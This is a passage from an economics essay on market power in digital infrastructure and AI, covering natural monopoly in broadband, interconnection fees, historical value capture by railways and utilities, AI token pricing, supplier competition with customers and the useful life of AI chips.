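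The feudal label also faces a simpler objection. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review essay in *American Affairs*, observes that supermarkets have had similar power over their suppliers for decades, and that French farmers were protesting about it in the 1960s. If Amazon's treatment of sellers is feudal, so was much of post-war retailing. This weakens Varoufakis's case, but it supports Wu's just as much, since it suggests that an intermediary can squeeze its suppliers under ordinary capitalism. A company can invest and compete while also collecting a rent, and Morozov and Durand disagree mostly about what to call such a company.

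### Competition and the state

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" for the process by which new products and methods wipe out old ones. He thought this process limited large firms far more than price competition among sellers of the same product. A canal owner, for example, has less to fear from a second canal than from a railway. A monopolist that expects a new product to make its market obsolete will behave better even before that product arrives. Profits from a temporary monopoly also pay for the next round of research. On this view, the state can do harm by intervening early, because it may remove the profits that would have attracted a challenger.

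Durand gives a good counterexample to his own argument. MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, and then Facebook displaced it. He grants that digital markets are open to such challenges and that the leaders have to keep investing because of them. But the example also fits the critics' argument, because MySpace's users ended up on another privately owned social network, which became much larger and far more profitable. Creative destruction can change who collects a rent without lowering the rent, and the critics' conclusion is about owners as a group.

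Varoufakis has a more sweeping answer to Schumpeter. He argues that Toyota could bring down General Motors because both sold cars in an open market. Today's dominant firms, he says, replace the market with a private space where they use their own algorithms to match buyers and sellers, so a new competitor would have to reach customers through the company it hopes to overthrow. This describes the position of a seller on Amazon fairly well, but not the arrival of ChatGPT, which OpenAI brought to an enormous public through an ordinary website.

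The critics disagree about what the state can do. Wu thinks that governments have broken such power before and can do so again. His proposals include antitrust suits, rules against favouring one's own products, bans on entering neighbouring markets, and price caps like those Europe places on card-payment fees. Kim notes Wu's warning that calling platforms natural monopolies is premature and even dangerous, since people might then accept them as inevitable. Durand and Rikap, however, say in an article for Social Europe that antitrust tools cannot control the big technology companies.

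Durand and Morozov have also debated whether technology companies or the government has more power in Washington. The introduction to their exchange, Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), opens with the billionaires who stood beside Donald Trump at his inauguration in January 2025. Some observers thought the billionaires had captured the government, while others thought they were paying tribute to a government that had subdued them. Durand regards China as an exception to his theory because the Communist Party has kept control of its technology companies. If so, whether a state acts depends on the particular government and time, and the argument cannot assume that it will fail to act.

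### The share innovators keep

The best-known evidence against the critics' conclusion comes from a 2004 working paper by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that American innovators in nonfarm businesses kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society between 1948 and 2001.

If a new process cuts the cost of making something by 10% and its price falls by the full amount of the saving, customers receive the whole benefit. If the price falls by less, the innovator keeps part of it. Nordhaus modeled this relationship and used national data on productivity, prices and profits to estimate how much of each cost saving producers kept. He put their initial share at about 7% and judged that competition then eroded it by about 20% a year. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, a 2005 version of the work, adds estimates for major industries and again concludes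 that innovators capture a minuscule fraction of the gains.

Suppose an invention saves society $100 million a year forever. Discounted at 9% a year, those savings are worth about $1.1 billion today. The inventor receives $7 million in the first year, and this income then falls by 20% a year, so it is worth about $24 million today, or 2.2% of the total. The inventor's share of the total is a × r/(r + d), where a is the initial share, r is the discount rate and d is the yearly rate of erosion. The table uses this formula with the same 9% discount rate, but only the first row uses Nordhaus's figures.

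| Initial share of the benefit | Erosion per year | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19.3% |

An average of 2.2% can hide large differences between innovations. If owners capture 1% of the value of innovations that make up 95% of the total, and 25% of the value of the rest, the average is still 2.2%. The critics are writing about the second group. The period also ends in 2001, when Google was three years old, and the estimate covers profits from innovating. It was not designed to measure what a firm earns by buying a competitor or by raising fees for sellers who cannot leave. A low percentage can also amount to great wealth, since 2.2% of $1 trillion is $22 billion.

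The estimate is still useful evidence. Over half a century that included computers, jet aircraft and antibiotics, customers received nearly all of the measured benefit, even though investors presumably wanted as much of it as they could get. Anyone who predicts a different result for AI needs to explain why it would be an exception.

### Trying and succeeding

Few people in this debate deny that firms try to extract rents. Morozov, the most severe critic of the feudal comparison, says they do so by locking in users, exploiting patents, buying challengers and paying for influence in Congress. The dispute is over how often they succeed and for how long. Firms with the same motives have had very different results, so we can't settle it by looking at motives.

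Far more people depend on the internet's free protocols than on ASML's lithography machines, but only the machines have an owner who can charge for them. The initial share in the table depends mainly on how good the next-best product is and what it costs to switch. Erosion depends on how fast rivals can copy or bypass the product, and on whether the law makes this easier or harder.

If rivals keep overtaking each foundation model within months, the model most resembles the table's third row, in which the owner starts with 30% of the benefit, loses most of it within a year and ends up with 3%. A developer can start again with a better model, but must pay for another training run. Cables and data centres are harder to bypass, because a rival must spend years and billions building its own, and may decide that neither owner would recover its costs if the market had two sets.

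## Natural monopoly and the internet's physical network

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower cost than two or more firms could. A market where revenue cannot cover the cost of two sets of cables may be one. A market with one seller is not necessarily a natural monopoly, because the seller may have bought its rivals or obtained an exclusive licence.

Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the exact condition. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. One firm is the cheapest supplier of Q if

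C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of splitting Q into two positive quantities, Q1 and Q2, and likewise for every split among more than two firms. Economists call such a cost function subadditive at Q. In a natural monopoly this holds at every quantity that customers might buy.

### A street of 1,000 homes

Suppose a line along a street costs $30,000 a month, mostly to repay the cost of digging, and each connected home adds $10 a month for equipment and support. The monthly cost in dollars of serving Q homes is then C(Q) = 30,000 + 10Q.

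| Lines in the street | Homes on each line | Total monthly cost | Monthly cost per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | $40,000 | $40 |
| Two | 500 and 500 | $70,000 | $70 |
| Two | 800 and 200 | $70,000 | $47.50 and $160 |

A second firm's line on the same street doubles the total fixed cost and halves the average number of customers per line. Together, the two firms spend $30,000 more than one firm would, no matter how they split the customers.

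If the owner of a single line charges $40, it breaks even and collects no rent. If it charges $90 and every home still pays, it collects a rent of $50,000 a month. A rival that won half the street would have costs of $70 a home, so it would profit if the price stayed at $90. But once both lines are built, Bertrand competition could push the price towards the marginal cost of $10, as it could for two equally good AI models. A rival that expects this won't build, so the price of $90 can last.

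If the rival did build and both firms settled at $70, the homes would save a total of $20,000 a month. The other $30,000 of the old rent would cover the cost of building and running the second line. Customers would be better off, but serving the street would take more resources, with no improvement in service unless competition brought one. A regulator that held a single owner to $40 would do better still, but it would have to know the owner's costs, and Joskow stresses that the owner usually knows them much better than the regulator does.

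A market can also stop being a natural monopoly as demand grows. In Joskow's example, a firm producing output Q has costs of 1 + Q², so its average cost is lowest at an output of 1 and rises after that. One firm is still cheaper than two at a total output of 1.2, where one firm costs 2.44 and two equal firms cost 2.72. At an output of 2, one firm costs 5 and two cost 4. Two firms become cheaper once output passes the square root of 2, about 1.41.

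### The handover of 1995

The US National Science Foundation opened its network, NSFNET, in 1986 to connect university researchers with supercomputers. Regional networks exchanged traffic through this backbone, which the foundation reserved for research and education. By the early 1990s the regional networks wanted business customers too, and new commercial carriers complained about competing with a subsidised network. The foundation shut the backbone down on 30 April 1995 and left private carriers to connect with one another. NSFNET had run over circuits belonging to the telephone company MCI, so the government had few public cables to sell, but it gave up control of the network through which the others connected.

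The National Science Foundation's *Network Access Point Manager, Routing Arbiter, Regional Network Providers* (1993), a call for bids to run parts of the new system, did attach conditions. The foundation would pay for several access points where any suitable network could exchange traffic with others, including commercial traffic. The managers of these points had to propose fair connection fees for the foundation to approve. The foundation would also help regional networks pay a commercial carrier, but only one connected to all the priority access points, in California, Chicago and New York. That subsidy would shrink each year and end within four years.

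These terms did not oblige a carrier to exchange traffic with any particular network, or limit what it could charge for doing so. Kesan and Shah, in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, a legal history from 2001, regard this omission as the foundation's main mistake. They also criticise the foundation for setting no minimum performance for the access points. The call for bids required the access points to keep up with the speeds of the networks attached to them, but it gave no measurable standard. In 1996 the foundation announced that it would stop sponsoring the access points.

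In *Internet for the People* (2022), the technology writer Ben Tarnoff argues that this handover led to the private internet's later problems. He told Laczó (2022), in *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?*, that the public had paid for decades of research and the government gave the result to companies with "no conditions, no compensation, no rules". Platforms later extended private ownership from the cables to what people do online, and in his view they collect rents there in data as well as money.

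Tarnoff accepts that the government never meant to run the internet indefinitely, but he objects to the speed and terms of its transfer to private control. Telephone companies presented full private control as the only way to bring the internet to the public. Tarnoff called this a false choice in an interview about his book (Hendrix, 2022, *Internet for the People*). Senator Daniel Inouye had introduced a bill to reserve up to 20% of telecommunications capacity for public uses, free of charge to libraries and similar institutions, but the industry successfully lobbied against it.

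"No conditions" is too strong, though Tarnoff is right that the conditions soon lapsed and left the public with no lasting share in the network. A bigger problem for his argument is that telephone and cable companies already owned the lines into people's homes. The foundation never owned those lines, so the handover alone cannot explain their owners' market power. Inouye's bill might have limited that power, but it would have done so by putting a new obligation on private property.

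### Investment and growth

In *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*, Kende (2025) defends the handover to commercial carriers. Once carriers could no longer rely on NSFNET, they had to invest in their own networks and find ways to connect them. The internet has grown from about 20 million users at the end of 1994 to more than 5.5 billion now, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on cables and broadband.

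Kende, who reviewed backbone mergers for the US communications regulator, the FCC, in the late 1990s, was more cautious in *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (2015). He accepted that nobody can know what would have happened if NSFNET had continued. The first popular web browsers had just appeared and would have brought a surge of traffic anyway. Some of the growth came from allowing commercial traffic, which a public backbone could also have done.

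Mueller (2016) makes a stronger case for private ownership in *How Privatization and Competition Freed the Web*, a review of a history by the economist Shane Greenstein. Many small firms could try different ideas without a central operator's permission. People who had run computer bulletin boards, which hobbyists dialled into to swap messages and files, could become internet providers with little money or training. Mueller also credits government rules with some of this success. As common carriers, local telephone companies had to serve all customers on the same terms, so they couldn't refuse to connect calls to an internet provider they disliked. Dial-up providers competed fiercely with one another, but they reached their customers over telephone lines that usually belonged to a single company.

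### Long-distance fibre

For a few years it looked as if the backbone would become a lasting oligopoly. Kesan and Shah report that five carriers controlled 80% of it in 2000. The largest, UUNET, had stopped peering with much smaller networks in 1997. Peering means exchanging traffic, usually without payment. A network that cannot peer has to buy transit, which means paying a larger carrier to deliver its traffic to the rest of the internet. UUNET charged $875 a month for each megabit per second of capacity, about twice what smaller backbones charged. One company estimated that the public access points were so congested that they lost 10% to 40% of the data packets passing through them. Large carriers avoided this problem by connecting to each other privately. Kesan and Shah concluded that the only way to become a large backbone provider was to buy an existing one.

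That was a reasonable reading of the market in 2000, but it soon changed. Investors had paid for an enormous amount of new fibre in the late 1990s. A company that digs a trench can lay extra fibres cheaply, and new equipment could send many colours of light down each fibre, so capacity grew faster than traffic. William Norton, who collected prices from network operators for many years, put the typical US price of transit at $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998, $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, went bankrupt in 2002. Kende wrote that, of the largest backbones of 1995, only Sprint survived in its original form by 2015.

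The surviving carriers bought bankrupt rivals, but the fibre remained in place. According to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, much of it is still in use, and web businesses gained far more from it than the investors who paid for it. Judged by costs alone, long-distance routes are good candidates for natural monopolies because extra traffic costs almost nothing to carry until the fibre is full, but their owners had little power over price.

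Long-distance routes support more competition than local access lines largely because more customers share the fixed cost. Suppose a route between two cities costs $100 million and carries traffic for 10 million homes. Building a second route adds a one-time cost of $10 per home. If a new access line costs $1,000 for each home it passes, a second one adds another $1,000 per home. A single supplier is cheapest in both cases, but duplicating the long-distance route adds so little cost per customer that several firms can survive. Antitrust authorities also helped preserve competition. They made MCI sell its internet business before it merged with WorldCom in 1998, and European regulators opposed the combined company's attempt to buy Sprint in 2000.

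### The line to the home

Broadband ended the arrangement that had kept dial-up competitive. In 2002 the FCC decided not to treat cable broadband as a common-carrier service, and in 2005 it gave telephone companies similar freedom for their broadband. Owners of lines no longer had to open them to rival internet providers on regulated terms. Many European countries kept such obligations, and in Britain dozens of retailers sell broadband over lines rented from Openreach, BT's network division. Joskow describes the same approach in electricity and gas, where regulators control the charge for using the network and let competing suppliers use it.

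Many American homes have two lines because one company built a network for telephone calls and another built one for television. Both could later carry internet traffic, so the country got a second broadband network without broadband revenue alone having to justify its cost. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for locally owned networks, estimated in 2020 that at least 83 million Americans could get broadband from only one provider. The FCC data it used counted a whole census block as served if a provider could reach one home in it, so the true number was probably higher.

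Studies of local competition mostly find that it helps customers, but the first few competitors seem to matter most. In *Does the Fourth Entrant Make Any Difference?*, Xiao and Orazem (2011) used data on American postal areas from 1999 to 2003 to estimate how large a market had to be to support another provider. If a new entrant forces prices down, every provider needs more customers to cover its fixed costs, so the market must grow disproportionately to support the entrant. They found that a fourth provider had little effect on how firms competed. The FCC's data grouped areas with one, two and three providers together, so the study couldn't measure the effect of a second provider.

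In *Decoding the Divide*, Paul and colleagues (2023) collected the plans that seven large providers offered at 837,000 addresses in 30 American cities and calculated the speed each plan gave per dollar, in megabits per second. Cable companies offered up to 30% more speed per dollar in neighbourhoods where they competed with a fibre network. The improvement may be a faster connection at the same price, which is worth less to a household that would have preferred a smaller bill. Fibre companies also tended to build in richer areas, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between neighbourhoods.

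Tarnoff points to more than 900 networks owned by American towns or by their own users, which he says tend to offer better service at lower cost. One of the best known is in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the city launched a gigabit service in 2010. *Community-Owned Fiber Networks* (Talbot, Hessekiel and Kehl, 2018) compared basic plans in 27 places where a community-owned fibre network faced a private competitor. Averaged over four years, the community network was cheaper in 23 of them, by between 3% and 50%. Part of this difference could be rent that the private companies collected, and part could reflect cheaper finance, since Chattanooga paid for its network with a bond issue and a federal stimulus grant, as The New Republic reports.

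More recently, mobile companies have become serious competitors. They sell home broadband over masts they had already built for phones, which spares them most of the cost of a new access network. T-Mobile and Verizon together had about 11 million such customers at the end of 2024. Comcast lost 199,000 broadband customers in the first three months of 2025 and began offering new customers a five-year price guarantee, which a company with no competition would have had little reason to do. But radio capacity is limited, and a mast that serves a few hundred homes well may not be able to serve several thousand.

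### Terminating monopoly and network fees

A video company can buy transit from many carriers, but each carrier has to hand the video to the viewer's internet provider for delivery. That provider has a terminating monopoly, because nobody else can deliver traffic over that household's connection. Competition for subscribers does not remove this monopoly. Even if ten providers serve a city, each is still the only route to its own customers, and few households choose a provider based on what it charges video companies.

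Suppose a video service earns $3 a month from each home after its other costs. The home's internet provider could in principle demand almost all of that as a fee for carrying the video. But the service can threaten to withdraw, and the provider may then lose subscribers who wanted to watch. The fee depends on which side would lose more, so a famous service has a much stronger position than a start-up. In early 2014, Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection after months of poor picture quality. By March, Netflix's average speed on Comcast's network was about two-thirds higher than in January.

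Carriers argue that a few companies send most of the traffic and should pay fees toward the capacity it needs. Opponents answer that subscribers requested that traffic and have already paid to receive it. Where retail competition is strong, as in Chattanooga, carriers may have to pass the fees on to subscribers as lower prices, which leaves little rent. They can keep more of the money where competition is weak, as in a town with one cable company.

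Telephone regulators faced this problem long before streaming. To complete a call, the caller's phone company has to pay whatever the recipient's company charges. The European Union now caps that charge at 0.2 euro cents a minute for calls to mobile phones.

Since 2016, South Korea's rules have made large internet providers pay one another for the traffic they send. A provider that hosts a popular service on its network therefore faces larger bills from its rivals, and has a reason to pass them on to the service. Facebook had kept copies of its content on the network of KT, one of the providers. During a dispute over who should pay the new charges, Facebook sent some users' traffic through connections abroad, and their service slowed down. Netflix fought a long court case with SK Broadband over fees before the companies settled in 2023.

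The streaming service Twitch left South Korea in February 2024. Its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said that network fees there were ten times higher than in most other countries. Twitch had already lowered its maximum picture quality in Korea to save money. The figure is Twitch's own, and the company was losing money elsewhere too, but fees on this scale are harder for a marginal service to absorb than for Netflix. In a trade agreement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its policies on network fees.

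Net neutrality rules limit what a provider can do with its terminating monopoly. They generally stop it from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from selling faster delivery to websites. Their effect on fees for connecting two networks varies. A provider barred from deliberately slowing Netflix's videos might still refuse to expand a crowded connection until Netflix pays.

The United States has no federal net neutrality rules. The FCC adopted strong ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. The court held that broadband is legally an information service, so the FCC cannot regulate it as a common carrier. Some states have their own rules. California's 2018 law forbids internet providers to charge websites for access to their subscribers, including by using fees for connecting networks to evade the law's other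 protections.

The European Union has required equal treatment of internet traffic since 2016, but it does not set the price of connections between networks. In 2024 a court in Cologne ordered Meta to pay Deutsche Telekom about €20 million for direct connections. Meta then sent its traffic through another carrier, which still had to hand it to Deutsche Telekom to reach Deutsche Telekom's customers. Large European carriers have campaigned for a general fee on the biggest senders of traffic, but the EU's telecoms regulators said in 2022 that they had found no evidence to justify one. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would keep the rule on equal treatment and offer carriers and content companies a voluntary way to settle disputes, without imposing a fee. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

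## How much of the value created on a network its owner can take

An internet provider that asks Netflix for a fee wants part of what Netflix earns over the provider's lines. Value capture is the share of a product's value that its supplier keeps. If a customer would pay at most V for a service that costs C to supply and sells at price P, the supplier captures P − C and the customer keeps V − P. The supplier's share of the total gain is (P − C)/(V − C).

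The share of a network's value that its owner can take varies widely by industry. The Capital Gains newsletter post *Capital-Intensity, Value Creation, and Value Capture* treats railways as a classic case. A railway might serve three farms, each with one ton of grain to send to Chicago. Carrying each ton costs the railway $10, and the farms would pay at most $15, $25 and $35, so shipping all three tons could create $45 of value beyond the cost.

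| Price per ton | Tons carried | Railway captures | Farms keep | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 for everyone | 3 | $6 | $39 | $0 |
| $25 for everyone | 2 | $30 | $10 | $5 |
| The most each farm would pay | 3 | $45 | $0 | $0 |

If a monopoly railway must charge every farm the same price, it earns the most by charging $25, which takes two-thirds of the possible gain. To take all of it, the railway must know what each farm would pay and stop the first farm from shipping the third farm's grain at the lower rate. The farms do far better when a regulator or a competing line keeps the price at $12.

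### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, compares AI with three earlier networks whose ownership became concentrated. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, costing investors over $2 billion, and regional monopolies followed. By the mid-2000s, a handful of carriers held most of the broadband network.

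Customers nevertheless kept much of the benefit. Iowa farmers who could ship grain to Chicago specialised in particular crops and bought machinery and fertiliser, while the railway received only the freight charge. Factories with electric motors no longer had to arrange their machines around the belts of a central steam engine, so they could adopt continuous production and later assembly lines. The power company earned the same from two factories that used the same amount of electricity, even if one was more productive.

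Kshirsagar gives four reasons. Owners charged by the ton, the kilowatt-hour or the amount of bandwidth, rather than taking a share of what customers earned. They saw little of what customers did with the service. They lacked the skills to run farms, factories or websites, and regulators blocked some attempts to expand. Their tracks, power stations and cables lasted for decades, so other businesses could keep using them after the investors lost their money. He thinks AI lacks all four protections.

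The historical half of this comparison depends on law. Kshirsagar acknowledges that the limits on railways began with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and took nearly two decades to become effective. Before then, railways often charged a small town served by one line more for a short journey than they charged a city for a longer journey over the same track, because several lines competed for the city's traffic. Large shippers also negotiated secret rebates.

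Even with regulated rates, railways sorted freight into classes and charged more to carry a ton of shoes than a ton of coal on the same trip. Regulators accepted this practice for decades. It was a rough way to charge according to value, since the owner of expensive goods could usually afford a higher rate.

Railways also knew more than how much their customers shipped, because the waybill that travelled with each consignment named the goods, the sender and the destination. In 1872 several railways agreed to give a group of oil refiners, including Standard Oil, copies of competing refiners' waybills, along with rebates and part of the freight charges those competitors paid. Protests ended the scheme before it took effect. Several railways also competed with their own customers by owning coal mines in Pennsylvania while carrying coal for independent mines. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways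 from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

Some railways captured value more directly, by selling land. According to Brookings, the Pacific Railway Act of 1862 and its amendments gave companies alternating one-mile sections of public land along their tracks, which they sold to settlers and speculators. A new line made nearby farmland more valuable, so companies collected part of the farmers' future gain in the sale price, whatever they later charged for freight.

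Insull offered low electricity rates to factories and streetcar companies, which might otherwise have generated their own power, while households had no alternative. Regulators later set how much profit utilities could make. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that a guaranteed return gave American utilities the confidence to build ahead of demand, which lowered prices through the 1950s and 1960s.

Mobile carriers charged by value when they could tell one use from another. In 2008 the large American carriers charged 20 cents for a text message outside a bundle. A message holds at most 140 bytes, so a million bytes sent as texts would have cost over $1,400. The charge collapsed once customers could send messages over an ordinary data connection.

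Before regulation, network owners took more of the value where customers had no alternative. Kshirsagar is right that AI has no equivalent of the rate caps that later protected shippers and factories. AI customers therefore depend on competition between suppliers, which towns with a single railway often lacked.

### Tokens and kilowatt-hours

Kshirsagar argues that AI suppliers can take more as an application succeeds because they charge by use. He accepts that railways and electric utilities also charged by use, but says AI differs because no regulator caps the price of a token. The size of the bill and the application's success are better considered separately.

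A small company sells lawyers a tool that drafts contracts. It starts with revenue of $10 million a year and uses a trillion tokens at $2 per million. The last column shows what the model's developer would charge if it took a 20% commission on revenue instead of charging per token.

| What changes | Revenue | Tokens | Token price per million | Token bill | Bill as share of revenue | 20% commission |
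|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $10 million | 1 trillion | $2 | $2 million | 20% | $2 million |
| Lawyers accept a tripled price | $30 million | 1 trillion | $2 | $2 million | 7% | $6 million |
| Three times as many lawyers subscribe | $30 million | 3 trillion | $2 | $6 million | 20% | $6 million |
| Agents do more work on each contract | $20 million | 10 trillion | $2 | $20 million | 100% | $4 million |
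| The same, with cheaper tokens | $20 million | 10 trillion | $0.80 | $8 million | 40% | $4 million |

A per-token charge depends on how much a model is used, like an electricity bill. If lawyers decide that a contract-drafting tool is worth three times as much, the developer of the underlying model receives nothing extra. If the tool's agents start reading every earlier contract before drafting a new one, the token bill rises tenfold and uses up all the tool's revenue. Even then, the model developer gains only the part of the price above its inference cost.

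The last row reflects a real fall in prices. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to a Chinese report on the company's earnings call (王 and 谭, 2026). She also said that OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier. That growth includes new customers, so it doesn't measure how much a typical application's use has increased.

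Developers do have ways to charge according to value. They sell models of different quality at very different prices, so a law firm checking a merger agreement may choose the best one while a shop sorting emails chooses a cheap one. This resembles the railway's freight classes, except that customers choose their own class. Large customers also negotiate private contracts, whose terms Kshirsagar calls opaque. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that licensing and outcome-based pricing would let the company share in the value created in fields such as drug discovery. Such an agreement would be much closer to taking a share of the crop.

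Kshirsagar adds that AI suppliers have a more central role than cloud computing suppliers did. Netflix rented servers from Amazon but ran its business on its own software. In many AI applications, the reasoning happens inside the supplier's model, an arrangement he calls "renting cognition". This suggests that customers depend more on the supplier, but a comparable rival model still limits what the supplier can charge, as it did for the law firm choosing between two developers.

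### What a supplier learns from usage

A model developer's billing records alone can show which customers are growing, which models they use and when. The requests may reveal much more, because an application usually sends the model standing instructions along with each user's question, and those instructions may contain a good part of what makes the application work. A railway could learn from a waybill what a customer was shipping, but not how it was made.

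Contracts restrict some uses of this information. In March 2023 OpenAI said it would stop training on data that customers sent through its API unless they agreed. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 also ruled out training on customers' content. Even with such a ban, a developer could still learn from its billing records, for example, that its fastest-growing customers all sell coding tools. Customers can reduce what the developer sees by using its models through another company's cloud, but then they have to trust the cloud company.

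The same contracts limit how customers can compete with the developer, but leave the developer free to enter its customers' markets. OpenAI's terms have barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's have contained a similar clause.

Kshirsagar warns that Microsoft could observe what businesses build with OpenAI's models and that Google could see which applications succeed on Gemini. He describes the companies' ability and incentive to use customers' data to copy products, but gives no case in which either did so. A model developer can also notice a popular application without private data, because the press often reports an application's revenue and number of users.

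### Competing with customers

Suppliers have entered their customers' markets. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, in February 2025, when the coding tool Cursor was one of its biggest customers. OpenAI released its own coding agents that spring. In early 2026 Anthropic added legal tools to one of its Claude products, and shares in Thomson Reuters, which used Claude in its own professional assistant, fell by more than a tenth in a day. The fall reflected investors' fears, since customers had not yet had time to leave.

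Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, another coding tool, was closer to foreclosure. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of the company's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason not to supply a rival, but Windsurf's users lost a service because of an expected purchase that never went through.

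*To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that control of the infrastructure will determine whether a few large companies or many entrepreneurs build future applications. Cursor's first year of competing with its supplier only partly supports this. Cursor kept growing, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in late 2025, and released its own model, but a customer without its money and engineers might have had a harder time.

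A developer can disadvantage such a customer without refusing to supply it, through what competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. Suppose the developer's coding tool and an independent one each charge $20 a month, and an average subscriber uses tokens that cost the developer $10 to produce but sell for $30 through its API. The developer earns $10 on each subscription to its own tool. The independent tool, if it buys tokens at the list price, loses $10 on each subscription even if its software is better.

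Telecom carriers have used the same tactic, although Kshirsagar sees little competition between them and their customers. In 2003 the European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million for charging competitors more for access to its lines than its own retail customers paid. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2009, ruling that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals does not break the law merely by squeezing their margins. The developer of an independent AI application would therefore probably have more legal protection in Europe than in the US.

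Customers may still gain from a supplier's entry. The developer's tool gives lawyers another option, and a developer selling directly to users can leave out the independent firm's markup. But the developer could use its token prices to weaken the independent tools, then raise its own subscription price once few of them remain.

### The useful life of a chip

Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, because better chips arrive quickly and heavy use wears out the old ones. He argues that if a bust came in 2027, a data centre full of two-year-old H100s would be comparatively worthless, so nobody could use it to challenge the largest companies. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which went on sale in 2022 and was followed by Blackwell and then Vera Rubin.

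Companies assume longer equipment lives in their accounts. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, so a $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over three years or $5,000 a year over six. theCUBE Research finds that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of their servers from three or four years in 2017 to six by 2024. In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers back to five years, which added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Clapham (2025) notes in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* that Amazon attributed the change to faster technological development.

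Hudson Labs reports that Meta, by contrast, extended the estimated useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.29 billion over the first nine months of 2025. These figures are managers' estimates and cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips. A longer estimated life also raises current reported profits.

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks chips last much less than the five or six years assumed in the accounts, compared with 40 to 45 years for steel mills and rail tracks. He considers an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital (Fortune, 2026). That test is sensible for deciding whether to buy a chip. Once the chip is bought, Marshall's reasoning about printing presses applies, and the owner should keep it running as long as it earns more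 than its running costs. A chip that was a terrible investment for its first owner can therefore still be useful to whoever buys it after a bankruptcy.

Rental prices in 2026 do not support a three-year limit. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean report using data from the trading platform Ornn, puts the rental price of the four-year-old H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. The newer B200 rented for $6.75. Estimates of the H100's price vary. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. Kress, who works for the company that sells the chips, said customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. "Up to" describes the best case, but the market data also show strong demand for old hardware.

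These prices come from a shortage. By 28 November the B200 had reached $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and companies that couldn't get new chips were renting old ones. A bust would leave too many chips and too few customers, so today's high rents are a poor guide to prices then, and running costs are a better one. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses perhaps 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 15 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the October transaction price fell by three-quarters, the chip would still earn 69 cents an hour, leaving 54 cents after electricity for space, staff and repairs.

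Scarce electricity could shorten a chip's useful life. At the September prices, an H100 earned about $2.20 an hour for each kilowatt it used, while a B200 using 2.1 kilowatts earned about $3.20 an hour per kilowatt. An owner with a fixed power supply and enough new chips would replace the H100 even though it still covered its running costs. The displaced chip could go to a site with spare power, if one were available.

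How quickly the chips wear out is harder to judge. Meta reported in 2024 that, during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused 72. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have been lost a year, and more than half would have survived for six years. The actual loss could be lower because engineers can return many faulty chips to service, or higher because older chips may fail more often than new ones.

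Chips last longer than Kshirsagar says, but not nearly as long as railway track. His argument is stronger for companies trying to train the best models than for businesses that only want to run a model cheaply, since a firm training on old chips would need more of them, and more power, to match a rival with new ones.

### What a bust would leave behind

Wheeler (2026), who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896. Spending peaked at $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5% of national output. When lines went bankrupt, financiers with money could buy and combine them for far less than they had cost to build, as J.P. Morgan's syndicate did in creating the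 Southern Railway.

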